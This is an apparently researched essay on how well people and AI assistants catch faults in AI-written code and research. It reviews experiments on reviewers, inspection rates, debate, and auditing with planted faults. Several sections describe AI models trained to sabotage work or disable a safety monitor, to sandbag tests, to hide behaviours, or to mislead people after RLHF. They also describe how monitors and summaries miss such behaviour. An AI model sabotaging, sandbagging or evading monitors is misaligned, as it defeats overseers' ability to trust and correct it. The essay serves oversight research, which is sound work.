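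People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

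Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact figures could easily change with a larger sample, but it is unsurprising that skill helped. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The effect also appears only when the defects after a visible failure are split by timing. Across all tasks, people caught 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reviewers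 of good AI systems, who will see long runs of correct work between failures.

Short tasks help test whether people can recognize a fault without the added difficulty of reading a lot of code. In these tasks, people missed faults even in a single function with the requirements at hand. The results don't show how well a maintainer would do in a codebase she has known for years, or how recognition changes when a fault depends on several distant files. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and at least one made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, so the catch rate may be lower than professionals would achieve on work that mattered to them. But two thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, which gave participants more cause for suspicion than most reviewers have and may have raised the catch rate. Because researchers planted the defects and included no human-written code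 for comparison, the experiment doesn't show whether AI-written faults are harder to see than human ones.

### Wrongly rejecting good work

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Some researchers hope that people could review a few AI-written assertions about what a program must do, instead of the whole program. Kaufman and colleagues therefore showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with an AI-written assertion about each function's result, and asked whether the assertion was correct.

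The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They reported about the same confidence in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. Adding a plain-language explanation did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

The errors can be subtle. Kaufman and colleagues open with a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A language model wrote an assertion for it that skips every pair of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing a list entry with itself. If the list contains 5 twice and no other close pair, the assertion rejects the right answer. The assertion reads like a fair translation of the description, and Kaufman and colleagues found in follow-up sessions that programmers often compare the two clause by clause.

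These rates make review less useful than it sounds. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 assertions and 900 are correct. Reviewers with the same accuracy would approve 666 correct assertions and 51 incorrect ones, cutting the error share only from 10% to about 7%. They would reject the other 283, and 234 of those would be false alarms. Real reviewers could run tests and take longer, but a false-alarm rate of 26% is far too high for any protocol that rejects a claim as soon as one of dozens of human checks fails.

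### Why people think they understand

Someone who misses a defect and feels sure of the result probably believes they have understood the code. Psychologists call a general form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who described the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a sewing machine or a photocopier, write out step by step how some of them work, and then rate themselves again. The ratings dropped after people had tried to explain.

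Education may not prevent this. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that this illusion may affect scientific thinking, which would matter for experts who review AI-written research.

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), applies the idea to programming. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand soon discover whether they understand it, because the change won't work if they don't, but they get no such signal when they approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests. Spinellis adds that language models' code looks plausible even when it is wrong. His argument rests on general psychology, not an experiment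 on reviewers, but it fits the high confidence observed in both experiments.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues, whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found that people became less sure they understood a political policy after explaining in detail how it would work. Listing reasons for supporting the policy did not have the same effects. By analogy, a reviewer who has to explain how a program handles a refund may find a gap that a reviewer who only justifies approving it would miss, though whether this works for code is a guess.

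### How fast people can read carefully

The functions in these experiments took minutes to check. For larger programs, reading time becomes the obstacle, and the main evidence for this is decades old.

In the 1970s IBM adopted a formal inspection procedure that Michael Fagan set out in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Four people with assigned roles first study the material alone. They then meet, and one of them, usually the programmer who wrote the code, paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others look for errors using checklists and leave repairs for later. Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours, because teams began to find fewer errors after that, and holding at most two a day.

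For operating-system code, Fagan reported 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 in the meeting. Each participant has to do both, so the combined rate is about 68 lines an hour. An inspection of a business program at the insurer Aetna went faster, at 709 lines an hour for preparation and 539 in the meeting, or about 306 combined.

Design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all reported errors in one IBM case and 82% in the Aetna program. The true rates may be lower, because both percentages leave out errors that nobody noticed, and even the Aetna count, which ran through testing and six months of use, could have missed some. Fagan was also assessing his own method with his employer's data, and Fagan's *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) lists him as president of a company named after him. Russell (1991), in *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments*,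 nevertheless reached a similarly favourable conclusion from inspections of 2.5 million lines of code at another company, Bell-Northern Research.

Later studies looked more directly at speed. The best known covered 2,500 code reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. It was published by Smart Bear, whose founder told Dr. Dobb's that the developers used the company's own review software. In an article for CM Crossroads, the company recommended reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes, and doubted that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was really looking at the code. Conley, a blogger who read the full study, quotes its finding that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average. But the total number of defects in the code was unknown, and reviewers may have gone faster through code that had few of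 them.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a training method in which developers record their own reviews and defects. Developers found a larger share of defects when they reviewed more slowly, even after the analysis allowed for differences in their ability. In code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects.

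For careful reading, 200 lines an hour is therefore a reasonable working rate, with about 70 for dense systems code and 500 as a generous upper limit. At Fagan's maximum of four hours a day, one inspector can read 800 lines a day, or about 176,000 in a working year of 220 days. A program of 100,000 lines takes 500 hours. If an AI agent writes 10,000 lines a day, 12 or 13 full-time inspectors are needed to keep up, and they might still miss nearly half of the defects. All these rates come from code that people wrote, and AI-written code may be quicker or slower to read.

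### Whether supervisors keep their skill

The inspectors in these older studies were professional programmers. Future inspectors may have written much less code themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raises a similar concern about the operators of automated factories and aircraft. Automation takes away the routine work and leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs require a good knowledge of the process, which people gain by controlling it and seeing what happens, and lose when they stop. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

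Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. And if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear how a person monitoring the computer can tell which of its decisions to accept, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Not all of this applies to inspecting finished work, because an inspector can take breaks and checking a result can be far easier than producing it, as with the random test of a matrix product. The argument about skill is harder to dismiss. Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on work or practice on simulators, and pointed out that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to act. She also proposed that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and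 work at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this argument in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and debugging. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

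The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. Their explanation, which is close to Bainbridge's, is that the typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had caused them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Average quiz scores were 39% for the four people who had it write everything, 65% for the seven who asked it only about concepts, and 86% for the two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners.

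The experiment supports Bainbridge's claim that people learn less about work that a machine does for them, at least over an hour with one new library. It didn't test whether experts lose skills they already have, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. Participants also took a quiz rather than reviewing AI-written code, so it is plausible but untested that people with lower debugging scores would miss more defects.

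AI use does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores in later testing without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

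Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents itself weakens the abilities people need to do it. They cite studies from several fields that report weaker skills and less critical thinking after sustained use of automation. For programmers who review agents' code, the evidence of lost skill is still partly anecdotal. In an interview that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main experiment, one regular AI user said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

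## Experiments on people who inspect with an AI assistant

An inspector can ask an AI assistant to find faults, choose which parts of the work to inspect, and explain what those parts do. The assistant may also report that it found no faults. These cases require very different amounts of trust in the assistant.

Inspectors need to trust an assistant least when it reports a fault they can test. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, three of the 12 people who received a function that ignored refunds failed to fix it. An assistant could have told them to enter a charge and an equal refund, and they would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. This test works even if the assistant is careless or hostile. When an assistant reports no faults, the inspector has nothing to test and has to search the function again to confirm the report, which is the work the assistant was supposed to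 save.

The value of an assistant's clean report depends on how often the assistant recognises flaws, as with a human inspector, but also on whether it reports the flaws it recognises. If a maintainer thinks there is a 5% chance of a critical flaw, a clean report from an assistant that finds and reports 90% of such flaws lowers that estimate to about 0.5%. A clean report from an assistant that conceals such flaws leaves the estimate at 5%.

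An untrusted assistant can therefore do most of its damage by pointing the inspector at harmless parts, making a faulty part sound reasonable, or staying silent. Debate is meant to reduce this danger by rewarding a second system for exposing what the first left out, but Zhang and colleagues note that people usually review a single model's answer.

AI reviewers already report faults in short programs accurately enough for the reports to be worth checking. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), AI reviewers judged programs, explained any fault and wrote a fix. At the rates Farrag measured, if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, the reviewers would produce 9.2 fixes that pass the tests and wrongly reject about five of the 90 correct programs. A person could check about 15 reports instead of reading all 100 programs, though a fix that passes the tests may still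 contain a defect they miss.

### Assisted auditors looking for planted flaws

Research code is a harder case. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* (2026) describes a test built from nine machine-learning projects. The researchers made altered versions in which a small edit reversed or otherwise changed the project's main finding. Auditors received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code was an altered version. They estimated the probability that it was and listed up to five proposed fixes in order.

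The human auditors had 15 minutes with the paper and 1 hour and 45 minutes with the code. They could run experiments and use language models, and were given a finished audit by GPT-5.2. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, the experiment used 31 people and 11 altered versions. The table compares the human auditors with the best AI auditor working alone. Its first column gives the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen altered project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%.

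| Auditor | Rates the altered project as more suspicious | First proposed fix is right | One of five fixes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 68% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 77% | 42% | 53% |

Assisted people did no better than the best AI system, and neither was reliable. Part of the gap in the first column may come from people using probabilities differently. Some were far more suspicious than others, so pooling everyone's ratings lowers the score even if each person ranks projects sensibly. The auditors also found two hours short and relied heavily on language models to understand the code. Nobody audited without AI, so the test didn't measure how much the assistance helped.

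The type of flaw mattered more than the type of auditor. Gemini almost always located errors in code or mathematics within five guesses. It did much worse on questionable design choices, such as poor settings or unsuitable data. For four of these flaws, every auditor's five guesses included the right fix less than 20% of the time. The researchers judged omissions the hardest, because an auditor has to notice that something important is missing.

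Reported faults also have less of an advantage when they are design flaws. A bug report usually includes an input that makes the program fail, but a report that an experiment used the wrong data may lead only to an argument about whether the choice mattered, and settling it can require rerunning the experiment. Ordinary research code contains many odd but harmless choices. These made Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors too suspicious of honest projects and took up places on their lists of fixes.

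An assistant's advice about design choices can depend on the order in which it reads them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. Each pair contained a plan from a published paper and a copy with a flaw added, which typically changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder plan, once with the original first and once with it second. Opus 5, one of the two strongest models tested, was right both times on 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This score understates its general ability, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for other models, and they estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid.

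The models tended to favour flawed plans that looked more specific, more open about their methods or more conventional. In one example, a model read the original plan first and described a decision to exclude some failures as a red flag. When it read the plans in the other order, it praised the same decision. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would probably have found it persuasive.

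But an inspector can use this inconsistency. The strongest models chose correctly on 86–88% of single presentations. Combined with the 77.9%, this implies that Opus 5 contradicted itself on roughly 16–20% of pairs and picked the flawed plan both times on only about 2–6%. Asking twice, with the order swapped, would therefore expose most of its errors, even to someone who knew nothing about the subject. This works only when there are two versions to compare, and an inspector often has only one.

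### When the summary loses the evidence

An assistant can find a fault but fail to bring it to anyone's attention. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found this when testing how Anthropic checks new models before release, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor while appearing to repair it, but did not train them to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models served as controls.

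An automated auditing agent put five models, three of them saboteurs, through about 2,100 test conversations, scored each conversation and wrote a summary report. A human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's overall report and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had nevertheless caught the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained lesser misbehaviour. The researcher recovered the evidence by opening the conversations with the highest scores. A manager who read only the summary would have been falsely reassured, even though the agent was not trying to deceive anyone.

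The researcher still depended on the agent's scores to decide what to read. If the scores had been useless and 1% of the 2,100 conversations had contained clear sabotage, a person picking at random would have had to read more than 200 for a 90% chance of finding sabotage. A sensible inspector might spend most of the time following the assistant's ranking and the rest reading random picks, which the assistant can't influence.

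*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an older experiment in which the value of an assistant's code review depended on what it included. Some reviewers started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average had missed more than half of the faults that the researchers had planted. They found no more of the planted faults than people reviewing without help. Other reviewers started from a prepared review that listed every planted fault, and their final reviews usually kept the whole list. A complete list is a great help, but reviewers can't tell from the list itself whether it is complete.

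### Whether people know when to disbelieve the assistant

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the chatbot the same questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

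Alone, people were right 55% of the time. After talking to the chatbot, they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by adopting its original answers.

The shortfall came from people rejecting correct answers. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's original answer was wrong but, judging from the overall score, ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, people didn't have to work out the right answer because the chatbot gave it during the conversation. In 40, they caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

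Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This had no clear benefit overall, but in an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, these participants did better than the others when the chatbot's original answer was wrong. This is about what one would expect if hearing the other side makes people more sceptical in general, which would help when the chatbot is wrong and hurt when it is right.

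In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them online. One group also got advice from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. The advice gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after checking them.

The chatbots in these studies, GPT-3.5 in the first and GPT-4 in the second, were far weaker than current ones. Newer assistants are wrong less often, so people will usually do well to defer to them. But people also get less practice at spotting the remaining errors, and are less likely to know something the assistant doesn't. In a 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues found signs that this was partly because people knew things the chatbot didn't. On the trial's factual questions, people did worse when they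 talked to the chatbot for longer than one exchange, which suggests that many did well by answering what they knew and deferring on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which shows the same pattern. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to beat both when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI system when it was better alone. This matters for the difficulty limit because an inspector needs the most help when the assistant is the better of the two.

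### Critiques, debates and training for approval

Researchers had begun testing ways to help the weaker partner some years earlier. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Saunders and colleagues had language models write critiques of summaries and found that these helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the approach to code. Critiques suit an untrusted assistant well because the reader can check for each problem they name.

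Explanations have a more mixed record. In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite work arguing that AI help improves human decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. By that standard, a good explanation of a program tells the reader what to test.

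Several experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes questions from a less knowledgeable judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human judges, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested advisers of different strengths, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues summarise all three as finding that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many errors in the human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the evidence that mattered. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

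This supports the central idea of debate, but the size of debate's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Kenton and colleagues found the advantage much less dependable when the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would, instead of being assigned the wrong one half the time. Recchia and colleagues say that both teams found the simple arrangement of letting the adviser choose hard to beat reliably.

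Breaking an argument into steps doesn't always help the judge either. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The protocols that end with one human judgment need that judgment to be more reliable than these were.

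Training can make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on human approval and found that people then accepted more of their wrong answers. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but they had become better at convincing people without becoming correspondingly better at the tasks. This is a small-scale version of what Christiano feared, a system trained to give answers that only look right to the checker.

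Training can also have the opposite effect. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce solutions that a weaker model could check, and Zhang and colleagues report that people in a hurry also found these solutions easier to check. So how informative an assistant's explanations are depends on what its developers rewarded, which inspectors usually don't know.

Inspectors can take two easy precautions based on these experiments. First, they can judge the work before seeing the assistant's opinion. Such measures, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduce overreliance on AI more than explanations do, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. Second, they can count an explanation as evidence only if it leads to a check that a wrong claim might fail.

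### Testing an assistant by planting faults

People can measure how well an assistant finds faults without understanding how it works. They can secretly add known faults to ordinary work, let the assistant inspect it, and count how many of those faults it reports. If it reports all 59 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it recognizes more than 95% of faults of that sort. Including some sound work shows how often it raises false alarms. When the assistant reports nothing, an inspector can then rely on a measured error rate instead of trust.

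But a test with planted faults measures only how well the assistant finds faults like the planted ones. Suppose the testers thought of kinds that make up 60% of real faults, and the assistant finds 95% of those but only 10% of the rest. The test would give a detection rate of 95%, although the assistant finds only 61% of all real faults. Nearly all the faults it misses are of kinds that nobody thought to plant.

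Even the way researchers plant a given fault can change the result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and could make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

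That 58.0% averages very different cases. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, but the 14 behaviours were the same throughout. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, it gave only a modest improvement, which largely disappeared when the models had also had the stronger training against confessing. A company that had tested its investigator only on models trained on documents would have badly overestimated how well it works.

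Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools uncovered relevant evidence when tested on their own but did not help the investigator that used them. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, and sometimes the investigator couldn't separate the useful output from noise or turn it into a correct guess. An assistant should therefore be tested together with the person who will use it, since even one that finds faults well may achieve little if that person can't make sense of its output.

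The answer key can also be wrong. Farrag repeated an earlier study in which AI reviewers had seemed to reject many correct programs. When Farrag's reviewers had to explain and fix what they found, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the original scoring, but only 5.9% after the labels were corrected. Many of the apparent false alarms were probably errors in the labels rather than mistakes by the reviewers. Any test that assumes the unaltered work is sound runs this risk.

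Tests can also mislead if the assistant recognises them. It might find faults diligently in tests and overlook them in ordinary use, or it might perform below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained several models, some to underperform on certain tests and some harmless, and another team tried to tell them apart. The second team misjudged most of the models, even after it received more powerful tools. This was partly because the first team had given harmless models odd habits that made them appear to be sandbagging.

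The contest involved few models and teams of only three or four people, so it can't be used to estimate a general detection rate. The first team was also trying to win, and an assistant that underperforms by accident may be easier to catch. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on one correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable as a remedy than as a way to identify which models had a hidden weakness.

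Treutlein and colleagues list awareness of testing among the things they still have to study for the Anthropic audit. Their saboteurs behaved badly quite openly, so the audit's success is little evidence that it would catch an assistant that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

### Whether anyone can inspect the assistant

Reading an assistant's internal state could help with this problem because it might reveal what the assistant has noticed but not reported. The most ambitious aim of this field, called interpretability, has been to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. An inspector who had such an explanation of the assistant might not need planted faults.

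The leading groups have turned towards more modest aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a shift at Google DeepMind over the previous year, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic in December. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to fully understand how models work. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to catch a model's misbehaviour when it goes unmentioned in its written output.

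Lindsey's reasons suggest the change is urgent. Models used to do much of their hard reasoning in text that people could read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. An inspector who relies on an assistant's written notes to learn what it considered may therefore learn less with each generation of models.

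*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to translate a model's internal state into ordinary language. The tool uses two language models. The first receives activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it works, and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

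During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to believe that it was being tested but did not say so. Someone who tests an assistant with planted faults would want to know this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods, which was wise because nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could in principle preserve the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

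So these tools share the strengths and weaknesses of other assistants. If a description mentions a suspicion of being tested, investigators can follow it up. An unremarkable description is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed or mistranslated the relevant part. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

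### AI systems that help build the checks

Both halves of the translation tool start as copies of the model they are supposed to describe. This is practical because a copy already represents information in the same way as the original. But if a model might misreport its own state, its copy might do the same.

The dependence extends to much of AI development. Treutlein and colleagues say that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for future models, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess whether newly trained models behave as intended. A fault in today's model could therefore affect the tools that would reveal the same fault in the next one. Their own experiment had a mild version of this problem, because the variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that graded answers for signs of sabotage was also the one from which all three saboteurs were made. In this experiment,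 the researchers could check the grades because they knew which models they had trained as saboteurs.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines what could go wrong over several generations. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months.

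The reviewers identified what they call precursor pathways, in which a model already in use weakens the developer's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model may be incapable of causing severe harm on its own. An argument that covers only what each model can do alone could therefore justify approving every model in the sequence despite the danger. The reviewers add that the weakening need not be deliberate, since staff who rely too heavily on AI may gradually let the safety systems deteriorate.

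The review describes a way harm could happen, but does not report that it has happened at Google. The planted-flaw tests give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since neither people with AI assistance nor AI auditors reliably noticed altered research code. Safety tools are also largely research code, and a monitor that fails to raise an alarm looks the same from outside as one that has no problem to detect.

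Developers can make some checks that do not depend on the good behaviour of the AI system that wrote them. If an AI system writes a safety monitor, people can test whether the monitor catches planted examples of known misbehaviour, which they keep hidden from that system. They can also write the most important part of a check themselves and keep it short enough to read in full. Both measures take up time that the AI systems were supposed to save, and the test covers only misbehaviour that somebody thought of.

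## Measurements of whether separate AI systems make separate mistakes

A second AI system that inspects the same work may find a fault that the first overlooked or concealed. The more often the two systems miss the same faults, the less the second one adds.

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of all faults. The share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The first term is the share of faults that independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the excess due to correlated errors. With m = 20%, two independent checkers both miss 4% of faults, while two checkers with r = 0.25 both miss 4% + 0.25 × 16% = 8%, twice as many.

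*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of this formula for checkers with different miss rates. The share of faults that both checkers miss can never exceed the better checker's miss rate, but it can vary a lot below that limit. If one checker misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%, then 0.5% of faults would get past both if their misses were independent, and 5% would in the worst case.

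People can improve a pair of checkers by making them more different or more accurate. In the example, lowering the correlation r from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces the joint misses from 8% to 6.4%. Lowering the miss rate m from 20% to 15% instead reduces them to about 5.4%.

With more than two checkers, m and r are no longer enough to determine the share of faults that every checker misses. The table shows this share in three imaginary cases. In all three, each checker misses 20% of faults, and in the last two, every pair of checkers has a correlation of 0.25.

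| Number of checkers | Independent misses | Some faults invisible to all | Difficulty varies gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

In the "invisible" case, 5.9% of the faults are invisible to every checker, and each checker independently misses 15% of the rest. Adding checkers therefore cannot reduce the share of missed faults below 5.9%. Engineers call the reason for such shared misses a common cause, which might be an ambiguous instruction that all the checkers misread or a misconception they all picked up from the same textbooks. In the last column, some faults are harder to see than others, but none is invisible, so extra checkers keep helping. Measuring only how pairs of checkers overlap can't distinguish these two cases, just as an average recognition rate can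 hide faults that an inspector never recognises.

### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. From the late 1970s, some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. Some also hoped to save testing effort by accepting a result as correct if two versions agreed on it, without working out the answer independently. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

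*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same precise specification of what the program should do and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference version.

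Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in opposite directions or in the same direction, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

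Knight and Leveson suggested that different people may make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. Testing may also make the remaining mistakes more alike, by removing individual slips and leaving the subtler faults that people share. That possibility also matters for AI-written work, which usually reaches an inspector only after passing many tests.

Some supporters of the voting method disputed the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied only one small program, and in their original conclusion they had already accepted that voting might still make software more reliable, though by less than it would if failures were independent.

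In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, even in programs written in different languages. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty versions used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous even though a small one would contain them.

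Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. In the worst groups, the vote was wrong on 419 inputs because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each.

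An inspector comparing separate versions can find more mistakes by investigating every disagreement instead of taking a vote. A mistake then stays hidden only if all the versions make it.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

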